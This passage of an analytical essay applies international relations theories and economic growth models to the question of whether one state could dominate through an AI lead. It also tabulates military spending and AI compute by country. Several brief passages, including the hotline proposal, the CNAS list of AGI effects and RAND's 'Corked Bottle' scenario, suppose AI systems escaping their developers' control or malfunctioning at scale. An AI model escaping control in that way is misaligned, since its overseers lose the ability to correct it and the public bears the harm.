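Power can settle the choice in at least two ways. If A can commit to its standard first, B's best reply is to adopt that standard and get a payoff of 1. Or A's home market may be so large that its standard is worth 2 to A even if B refuses to use it. A then does better with its own standard whatever B does, and B, knowing this, adopts it without A having to threaten anyone.

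Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used games like this to argue that power matters more to social rules than most economists think. Krasner's cases also fit this argument. No country could solve the problem of radio interference alone, so governments agreed on rules for frequencies and changed them when the balance of power changed. Some states could broadcast across borders or observe other countries from satellites without the others' help. Governments disagreed about the basic principles for these activities and did not agree on common rules.

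Bretton Woods also fits the game well. Britain and the United States each preferred either monetary plan to none, and the United States, which had the gold, got its plan. The Baruch Plan does not fit, because the Soviet Union preferred no agreement to the American one. Being able to choose the rule gives a state little influence over another state that doesn't need a rule.

This theory is circular if the only evidence of a state's power is that it got its way. It is not circular where analysts can measure power beforehand, for example by gold reserves or market size. The charge of circularity is stronger where a state has several kinds of power and an analyst decides which one mattered only after seeing the outcome.

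### Gruber: joining at a loss

In Krasner's game every state gains from a common rule. In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999), Lloyd Gruber argues that a state may freely join an arrangement that leaves it worse off than before. This can happen when other states have *go-it-alone power*, meaning that they would gain from the arrangement even if the reluctant state stayed out. Once they go ahead, the reluctant state can no longer choose the old situation.

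Suppose three states each have a payoff of 10, and two of them plan a new trading club.

| | Each founder | Third state |
|---|---|---|
| Old situation | 10 | 10 |
| Founders go ahead, third state stays out | 13 | 4 |
| All three join | 14 | 7 |

The third state would like to stay at 10, but the founders will go ahead anyway because 13 is more than 10. That leaves it a choice between 7 if it joins and 4 if it stays out, so it joins and loses 3. The founders gain 8 between them, so they could compensate it in full and still be ahead by 5, but they have no need to. An observer who saw only that the state signed freely might wrongly conclude that it had gained.

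The result depends on how much the founders would get without the third state. If they would get only 9, they will not go ahead, and the third state can refuse and keep its 10. The strength that matters here is the ability to do without a partner, which military power does not always provide. In 1946, for example, the United States could not create a workable system of nuclear control without the Soviet Union.

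Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, applies the argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Canada and the United States had agreed on free trade before Mexico joined them, so Mexico could no longer compete with Canada on the old terms. Gruber (2004) argues in a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, that the architects of Europe's monetary regime could also remove the old situation. The clearest example may be the American and European withdrawal from the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade when the World Trade Organization replaced it.

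It is hard to prove that a member was worse off for joining, because nobody can observe how it would have fared if the old situation had continued. Mexico's government asked for a trade agreement, which could mean that it expected to gain or that it wanted to limit the damage. A government that opposed a scheme at first and joined only after others had gone ahead would be better evidence. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance welcomes its insight into why states join but disagrees with its explanation of why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

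### Keohane: rules after their makers decline

In *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane (1984) asks what happens to rules when the state that made them weakens. He accepts that a hegemon is often important, or even crucial, in creating a *regime*, the set of principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject. But he argues that a regime is easier to maintain than to create, so it can survive in conditions that would have been too difficult for creating it.

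Governments have partly practical reasons to preserve an institution they already belong to. It gives them a place to negotiate, information about who has kept their promises, and settled procedures for the next dispute, all of which they would have to rebuild if they let it collapse. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each state's policies happen to suit the others. States cooperate when they adjust policies that conflict, sometimes under threat of punishment.

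By the early 1980s, the United States had a smaller lead than in the 1950s, and Europeans deferred to it less, but the IMF and the trade agreement were still working. The IMF had survived the end of the fixed exchange rates it was founded to manage. Miles Kahler gives more recent evidence in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (2026). After the American tariffs of April 2025, other countries sped up trade agreements with one another instead of following the United States into protectionism as they had in the 1930s. But Kahler also finds that the major powers have weakened the World Trade Organization by stretching its exception for national security.

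An institution may also survive because nobody can change it, as with the Security Council veto. Keohane could answer that such obstacles are one reason rules are easier to maintain than to make, but then a rule's survival is weak evidence that other states still find it useful. Ikenberry objects that Keohane concentrates on the period after a hegemon's decline, although institutions also matter at the start, when a newly powerful state needs to win consent.

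### Acharya: norms from weaker states

Amitav Acharya, who studies international relations in Asia, objects that theories of this kind overlook the states expected to follow the rules. *How Ideas Spread* (2004) argues that governments adapt foreign *norms*, or standards of acceptable behaviour, to local beliefs and reject those that do not fit. Southeast Asian governments, for example, adopted regular regional security talks but kept their habit of informal consensus and resisted proposals that would have weakened their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) adds that weaker states write their own rules to protect themselves from stronger ones. At Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955, Asian and African governments endorsed non-intervention and opposed defence pacts that served the interests of great powers.

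Gilpin's supporters could reply that a norm without enforcement constrains only those who choose to obey it. The great powers have intervened in weaker states many times since Bandung. Creating a norm that powerful states can ignore with few consequences is closer to influence than to rule-setting under the definition in the first section.

The end of colonial rule is a stronger example of weaker states changing a basic rule about who may govern whom, against the wishes of several permanent members of the Security Council. In December 1960 the UN General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none, that colonialism must end. Britain, France and the United States abstained, and they had no veto in the Assembly. The declaration was not binding, and empires had already become expensive to hold, so it was not the only cause of decolonization. But it helped make colonial rule illegitimate, and Portugal,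 which held out longest among the large colonial powers, gave up its African colonies after a revolution in 1974.

Kahler goes further and expects any restored or new order to come from middle powers, regional bodies, networks of officials, companies and campaign groups, acting alone or together. The main obstacle, according to Kahler, is that many governments insist on large forums so that a few powerful states do not decide everything, but such forums usually work by consensus and often end in deadlock. Weaker states may therefore find it easier to write regional rules than global ones.

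### One AI leader, two rivals or many

The predictions in the table are inferences from these theories, which are not about AI. "One leader" means one state is far ahead of all others, "two rivals" means two states are close to each other and far ahead of the rest, and "many" means a dozen or more states have comparable AI.

| Theory | One leader (inferred) | Two rivals (inferred) | Many (inferred) |
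|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin | The leader demands new rules; the risk of war is highest while it is overtaking others | Each fears falling behind; old rules stay until one side prevails | No state can impose new rules, and old ones slowly lose support |
| Ikenberry | The leader can trade limits on itself for consent, most credibly if it is a democracy | Each makes such bargains with its allies, but few with its rival | No state has enough to offer for a bargain of this kind |
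| Krasner | The leader's standards win wherever everyone wants a common one | Two sets of standards, unless both rivals need a shared one | The coalition with the most to offer picks the standard |
| Gruber | Others accept the leader's terms, some of them at a loss | Each rival forms a club; states that can choose between clubs get better terms | Only a large coalition can go ahead without the rest |
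| Keohane | Existing institutions slow the leader down | Narrow agreements where interests overlap | Existing institutions survive, but new ones are hard to start |
| Acharya | Other states adapt the leader's rules to local beliefs | Weaker states write regional rules to keep both rivals at a distance | Weaker states have the most room to create norms |

If one state leads, the theories disagree most about what other states would get in return for accepting its rules. They might get little if Gilpin or Gruber is right, whereas Ikenberry's bargain would require real limits on the leader. A government could test this by checking whether the leader lets foreign inspectors into its AI companies or gives other states a say before cutting off their access to its models. A leader that did neither would not be showing the strategic restraint that Ikenberry's bargain requires.

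The third state in Gruber's example is in a stronger position when two rival clubs compete for it. If the second club offers it 8, the first must improve on its offer of 7 or lose the member. But this helps only if the state has a real choice. A country whose data centres, software and defence all depend on one side may lose more by switching than it would gain from the better offer.

Shared capability would not necessarily produce fairer rules. A group of states could still control something the others need, such as advanced chips or access to a large market, and use that control as the founders do in Gruber's example. If no group had such control, every state would have a say, but the deadlock Kahler describes would be more likely.

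### A windfall without a war

Ikenberry's theory leaves some room for a windfall of power in peacetime. He describes "war or political upheaval" as the start of a new order, and counts the end of the Cold War as a comparable moment, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. In 1990 the United States could extend its existing order rather than design a new one.

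A sudden AI lead could resemble that case, but it would be harder to turn into rules. In 1990 the Soviet Union was collapsing, whereas an AI leader's rivals might still be strong enough to refuse its terms. Like Sparta, they might also act early if they thought the gap would only widen, by sabotaging or attacking the leader's data centres. Keohane notes that modern hegemons, Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945, arose from victory in major wars, and he doubts that a future world war would leave any country able to lead a similar world economy. If he is right, the AI leader would have no safe way to make its lead decisive by force.

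The leader's own expectations may matter even more. In Ikenberry's theory, the victor accepts limits so that favourable rules will last after its advantage shrinks. A state that expected its AI lead to last, or to grow by itself, would have less reason to make that bargain. A large but temporary lead would therefore suit the bargain better than a permanent one. Under a permanent lead, weaker states would want promises more, but would have less to offer for them and no way to enforce them.

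### Promises between rivals

Two rivals who distrust each other cannot rely on goodwill to uphold an agreement, and probably cannot rely on democracy either. Kahler argues that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia now make foreign policy with small circles of loyalists and few checks from officials or parties. This makes their commitments much less credible. If Ikenberry's theory is right, two states governed this way would struggle to bind themselves to rules.

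The Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that rivals can make a lasting agreement even when one of them, like the Soviet Union, is not a democracy. But the treaty mostly restricted other states, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals. Rivals that agreed to restrain their own most advanced AI would have to give up more. Unlike in Krasner's game, each side would also be tempted to break the rule while the other kept it.

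A promise of this kind can enforce itself if both states expect to deal with each other for a long time and can detect cheating quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint by both sides is worth 3 a year to each, and an open race is worth 1. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year. Its rival then finds out and races too, so the cheat gets 1 in every later year. After three years, cheating has brought 7, and restraint would have brought 9. If the rival took three years to find out, cheating would bring 15 over that period.

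Keohane's institutions would help mainly with detection, by giving each side reliable information about the other. They would help much less if one year of cheating could produce a lead that the rival never closed. The cheater would keep earning 5 a year however fast the rival found out, and no later punishment would change that. Such rivals would need to detect preparations for cheating, such as a large undeclared data centre, early enough to respond. They could more easily make promises about accidents, such as to maintain a hotline or to give warning when a model escapes its developer's control, since neither side gains much by breaking them.

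## Economic models and scenarios of an AI lead

Whether rivals can trust each other's promises about AI depends partly on whether an early lead would fade or grow. Technological leads have usually faded because other countries bought, copied or stole the leader's inventions. AGI might be different because it could do much of the research and work behind the next advance. Tom Davidson makes the case for a growing lead with a single equation and a list of objections, and Tobias Sytsma tests it with a larger economic model. Neither tries to predict when AGI will arrive.

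### Faster growth for the larger economy

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and at equal growth rates it still would be in a century. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, that AGI could change this. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend that output on machines that do the work, and the machines would produce more output to spend. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

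In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Its output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is its output at the start and k is a constant that determines how much size adds to growth. At any moment the economy is growing at the rate k × Y(t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, a rival bloc produces the other 40, and k is 0.0005. The two do not trade with each other or copy each other's technology.

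| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth rate | Rival's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% | 5% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% | 5.9% |

The rival's output never falls and nearly triples in 33 years. For the first twenty years, the leader's share rises so slowly that a government might not worry about it. Most of the increase comes in the last few years, when little time is left to respond.

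The formula gives the leader infinite output four months after year 33, so the formula must break down before then. Davidson thinks the real limits are far off. Output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and he finds it plausible that factories and machines could eventually double in weeks. But a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and other countries would then catch up.

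The leader could prevent this by being the first to take unowned resources, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources. If it could not, expansion into space would make an existing lead permanent but would not create one.

### Trade, missing inputs and copying

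Countries that trade with one another grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. With the same equation and the same k, a bloc that started with 75 units of output to the United States' 25 would have about 99 per cent of the total after 26 years. The argument therefore works only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output.

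Davidson thinks AGI could give the United States a majority of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The comparison works only if it is applied to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because a share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold. That ratio is now about one to three, and an eightfold rise would make it eight to three, or a share of 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output without AGI.

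A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break could cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if all countries lost the same proportion, the leader would keep its share, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get terms that kept it ahead. The argument is weakest in assuming equal losses, because a leader that depended on foreign chip machines might lose much more than the countries that make them.

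Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that others can copy the leader's technology. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph of how the model improved with more computing power was enough to make similar models easier to build. Customers who rent a model can train their own on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

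Trade would also spread the technology because AGI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines German workers following instructions from American AI systems to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they helped to build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for such deals, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

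A government could forbid these sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson concludes that one country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the case he considers most likely, the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government might also make such an effort. He is unsure whether the effort would succeed.

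Members of such a bloc might also fear that some of their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away. But the fear could still make allies demand guarantees before joining, as weaker states do in Ikenberry's theory.

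Davidson applies the same arithmetic to a single company. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times before a competitor caught up. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, but Davidson first estimated that each doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. He later found faster doubling more plausible, though he still thinks a company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world in physical capital. A government would also have strong reasons to stop a company acquiring so much industrial power.

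### A model of two blocs

Davidson's equation does not include copying, so he can assess it only qualitatively. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) includes copying in a model of two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that feedbacks within the economy widen until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination, but covers only the economic gap.

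The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

- *Technology* is how good each bloc's AI is.
- *Deployment* is how widely each economy uses it.
- *Hardware* is the stock of chips, data centres and energy available to run it.

Followers usually narrow these gaps by copying the leader and building new capacity. But better AI encourages wider use, which yields data and experience that improve the AI further. Higher income also pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use.

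When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the race:

yearly change in T = aT + βD

yearly change in D = ρT + bD

T is the technology gap and D the deployment gap, both in logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal. a and b are the rates at which each gap would change on its own, and a negative rate means that the gap shrinks. If a is −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens its use.

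If a and b are both negative, the lead disappears only when a × b is greater than β × ρ. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, AI progress stalls. Both a and b are −0.25 and the feedbacks are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1, so 0.0625 is greater than 0.005 and the follower catches up. In another, a and b are −0.2 but both feedbacks are 0.9, so 0.04 is less than 0.81 and the lead grows even though copying constantly erodes the technology gap. Sytsma calls this a *development flywheel*.

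When *a* is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, a process often called an *intelligence explosion*. The technology gap then widens even if deployment contributes nothing.

A hardware shortage slows the leader by limiting how much AI it can use. But the leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford. If using that hardware brings enough experience and further income, the shortage protects its lead.

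### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs cover eight scenarios, which combine head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with investment that responds quickly or slowly to new opportunities.

The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the scenario. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the gap also widened, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

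A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. When investment was quick, a hundredfold gap appeared in 46 per cent of model runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of those with a two-year head start. A head start could widen a gap already set to grow, but it could not make a lead permanent where the feedbacks were too weak.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) included self-improving AI. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of the other 82 cases, more slowly, and the development flywheel alone produced two.

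These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's parameters, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew *a*, the parameter that determines whether AI reinforces its own progress, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 0.50 of that 0.80-wide range lies above zero, 62.5 per cent of the draws assume self-reinforcing AI from the start, and the ranges of the other parameters guarantee that the lead then grows. The follower could therefore catch up only in the remaining 37.5 per cent of draws, and it did so in more than half of them.

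The upper limit of 0.50 is based on several estimates. AI software has recently improved as if computing power doubled every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the gain would matter for the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of that would remain as a lasting gap after copying. The half and the quarter are simplifying assumptions. If only a tenth remained instead of a quarter, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and 40 per cent of the draws, rather than 62.5 per cent, would have self-reinforcing AI.

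About 78 per cent of the draws with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5 per cent of those without it. A reader who gives self-improvement an even chance would therefore get a hundredfold gap in about 42 per cent of cases, and one who gives it one chance in ten would get about 13 per cent. These figures still depend on the other ranges, which also favour the leader. Both feedbacks run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, whereas a × b can never exceed 0.108 when both gaps tend to close. Sytsma chose a wide range for the feedbacks for lack of data on them.

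The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and stays reliable and under control. It leaves out trade between the blocs, although trade is a main way for technology to spread in Davidson's example of the German factories. It also keeps the rate at which followers catch up constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a growing lead would level off at a very large but finite size.

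In the simulations, a head start of a few months can be enough for dominance if AI strongly reinforces its own progress. Otherwise, the follower often catches up, and extreme gaps are rare but possible.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that waits to act until the leader is five times richer. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the expansion of its data centres and supply chains. Under *ecosystem containment*, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

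| Policy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When strong denial failed, it still delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helped most against self-improving AI, where early strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases. The figures without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

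It is hard to see how a follower could carry out full-stack denial. In the model, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income simply lowers the parameters for the leader's growth. In practice, it could do this only if it or its allies controlled something the leader could not replace, such as a step in chipmaking. In the chip controls of the 2020s, the leader restricts the follower, with the United States limiting China.

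The leader does not respond in Sytsma's simulations either. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the race as a game between the United States and China in which each chooses whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose sabotage, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

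Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because expecting future dealings often helps rivals cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up and threaten both sides, such as misuse or the spread of the technology. These results also depend on assumed payoffs, but they are a reason to doubt that a rival would do nothing as the leader's share rose from 69 to 98 per cent.

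### Inventing and adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that the country that invents a technology first is often not the one that gains most from it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, that have uses in nearly every industry. He argues that the speed at which a country spreads such a technology through its own economy matters most. This spread within a country differs from the copying between countries that worries Davidson, but both weaken the advantage of being first.

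In the first industrial revolution, Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers who could put machines to use in many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy because machine tools and basic chemical processes spread across its industries. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading further and faster through American businesses.

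Sytsma's model cannot reproduce this pattern. Deployment is one of the three gaps it models, but every initial advantage is set at zero or above, so the leader in technology never starts behind in deployment or hardware. The simulations therefore exclude cases like Germany's, in which one country leads in science and another in using it. If the simulations had included such cases, some technological leaders would probably have lost their lead.

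Ding applies the argument to AI and concludes that the United States is better placed than China. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it has been weaker in software engineering skills and getting businesses to adopt new technology. Such an American lead would come from training and institutions and would build up over decades.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review Ding's book and find much of its history persuasive, but question how far it can guide policy. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding offers no way to tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Because productivity rises long after an invention, a change in the leading power also begins decades before anyone can see it, which is longer than most politicians plan for. Drezner adds that the book leaves out politics, though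 new technology always creates losers who may resist it.

David Kang, another contributor, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States but that China is. If he is right about Japan, its failure is weaker evidence for the importance of adoption than Ding believes. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen give the Japanese case more weight, because the rival theory, that dominance in key industries brings leadership, predicted the wrong result.

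Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be unique, because it replaces workers unusually fast and could spread by replicating itself. This is the most important doubt about applying Ding's history to AGI. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills. AI that could do the redesigning itself would shorten the delay and make being first matter more. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the sceptics' answer that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. A power station, for example, takes years to build, even if software may spread in days.

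### AGI as one source of power among several

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and considers what the United States or China could do with it. It concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." A government would have to use it for particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. For example, an AI system that could design a better weapon would add little to military power if the weapon were too expensive to produce.

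CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries. It could raise economic growth, give a government more influence over what people read and watch, or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape its developers' control on a large scale, or have political effects that result from these other changes. Loss of control and the political effects could weaken the country that develops AGI first. Sytsma's model covers only economic growth, so an AGI leader could do better or worse than the simulations suggest.

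The report also doubts that there would be a clear moment of victory. It discusses four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. These phases might blur together if nobody could tell when AGI had arrived. The two countries also differ in their focus on AGI. It has been moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but it is less central to Chinese AI developers than to those in Silicon Valley.

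Some recommendations to American policymakers suggest how a follower might behave. CNAS advises them to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. It also suggests rehearsing when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building it. If Americans would plan theft and intervention when behind, they should expect China to do the same. Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside, and Sytsma's model represents the follower's actions with only a few economic numbers.

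### What scenarios can show

Scenario exercises can include wars, accidents and political decisions that are hard to put into equations. In July 2025 RAND published eight scenarios by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them:

- In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI independently, which strengthens America's rivals, above all China.
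- In "The New '90s", a few centralised projects build it, and the United States pulls ahead while others trail behind.
- In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

In the first two scenarios, the outcome depends on how concentrated development is as well as how capable the technology becomes. This fits Davidson's view that copying and competition between companies are the main obstacles to dominance. "The Corked Bottle" is consistent with Chesterman's claim that large institutional changes follow crises. A worldwide halt would also need rules about who could restart development and who would check that others complied, and the states with the most advanced AI would be in a strong position when those rules were written.

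The name "The New '90s" suggests a return to that decade's distribution of power, which would not by itself give the United States control over the rules. The landmine ban and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court were both adopted in the 1990s without US support.

Scenarios are useful for making people explain how one event would lead to another and notice what they had taken for granted. They don't show how likely each outcome is, because eight scenarios do not each have a one-in-eight chance of happening, and a vivid one is no more likely than a dull one. Scenarios are also good at revealing disagreements. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government on the day after AGI appeared. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time participants thought the government had. Those who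 believed that being first gave a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal procedures.

The exercises are therefore evidence about how officials might behave, not about whether a first-mover advantage exists. Even so, a government that wrongly expected a permanent American or Chinese lead might attack data centres, or refuse an agreement, to prevent it.

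### From wealth to rules

None of these models explains how a richer state would get others to live under its rules. Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance", and that its political or military effects would depend on institutions, deterrence and the choices states make. A hundredfold gap in income would give the richer state huge resources for setting rules, but that state would still have to find a way to use them.

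A large economic lead does not always give a state even the power to block another state's actions. The American economy is already more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea is unusual, since its rulers tolerate extreme poverty and China has an interest in keeping the country stable. Most governments would find isolation much harder to bear.

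Superintelligence might remove the protection that nuclear weapons give. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states could develop countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power much poorer than the AI leader could still resist its threats of force, but might accept its rules anyway if it needed the leader's technology.

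That need would give a wealthy AI leader its best chance to set rules without force, by making access conditional, as the United States and the European Community did in the trade talks of 1994. The leader would have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power" if it could prosper without the countries that refused its terms.

But the policies that would make its lead last conflict with those that would give it this influence. Davidson argues that to outgrow the world, the leader has to keep its technology from spreading and may have to cut back its trade. A country that gets no technology or trade from the leader can't lose them by ignoring its rules. If the leader instead sells its AI widely, other countries come to depend on it, but they also learn from it and build up their own industries.

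The leader could try to sell only what would not help buyers catch up. Davidson wonders, for instance, whether American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technologies. This might work as long as the leader had no serious competitor. If a second bloc offered slightly worse AI without such limits, many countries would have good reason to buy from it.

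## Which states and companies hold AI capability now

The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, so a country that dislikes one supplier's terms has at most one large alternative. The same two countries have the largest military budgets. Other states are often strong in either arms or AI, but not both. Russia, Britain and France can veto UN Security Council decisions but have little of the world's AI. Taiwan and the Netherlands have small armed forces, but their companies are essential to making advanced chips.

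### Arms and AI side by side

The military figures below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), and "est." marks its estimates. The compute shares come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, and cover the compute that has gone to each country since 2022. Countries with a dash are among those that share the remaining 18 per cent or so. The last column lists goods that chipmakers and AI companies could not quickly buy elsewhere.

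| Country | Military spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Nuclear weapons | Share of AI compute | Frontier models | Supply that is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | Yes | 72% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | AI chip designs, design software |
| China | 336 (est.) | Yes | About 10% | Some months behind | Rare earths |
| Russia | 190 (est.) | Yes | – | None | No major one |
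| United Kingdom | 89 | Yes | – | None under British ownership; Google DeepMind is in London | Arm's processor designs, in part |
| France | 68 | Yes | – | None | No major one |
| Germany | 114 | No | – | None | Mirrors and lasers for chip-printing machines |
| India | 92 | Yes | – | None | No major one |
| Japan | 62 | No | – | None | Chemicals, wafers and machines for chipmaking |
| South Korea | 48 | No | – | None | Memory for AI chips |
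| Taiwan | 18 | No | – | None | Manufacture and packaging of advanced chips |
| Netherlands | 29 | No | – | None | The most advanced chip-printing machines |
| Saudi Arabia | 83 (est.) | No | – | None | No major one |
| United Arab Emirates | No figure | No | – | None | No major one |

The five permanent members of the Security Council spent about $1.64 trillion on their armed forces in 2025, or 57 per cent of the world total. They also have more than four-fifths of AI compute, almost all of it in the United States and China. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China on its military but has about seven times as much compute. It acquired 78 per cent of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so its lead in compute is still growing.

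Russia has the third-largest military budget, more than ten times Taiwan's and six times the Netherlands'. But no Russian company makes a frontier model or a part that foreign AI companies badly need. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. If governments tried to make an AI rule through the Security Council, three states with little AI could each veto it, while Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN, would have no say.

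Military budgets are only a rough measure of strength. SIPRI converts them at market exchange rates, which understates what China and Russia can buy, since soldiers and weapons cost less there. The American total fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because the United States sharply cut its financial military aid to other countries. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending, so the fall doesn't mean that American forces shrank.

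### How analysts count chips

Nearly every advanced AI chip goes through Taiwan for *packaging*, the step that joins the processor and its memory in one unit, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where the chips go next. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of these chips by number. Its share of computing power is lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

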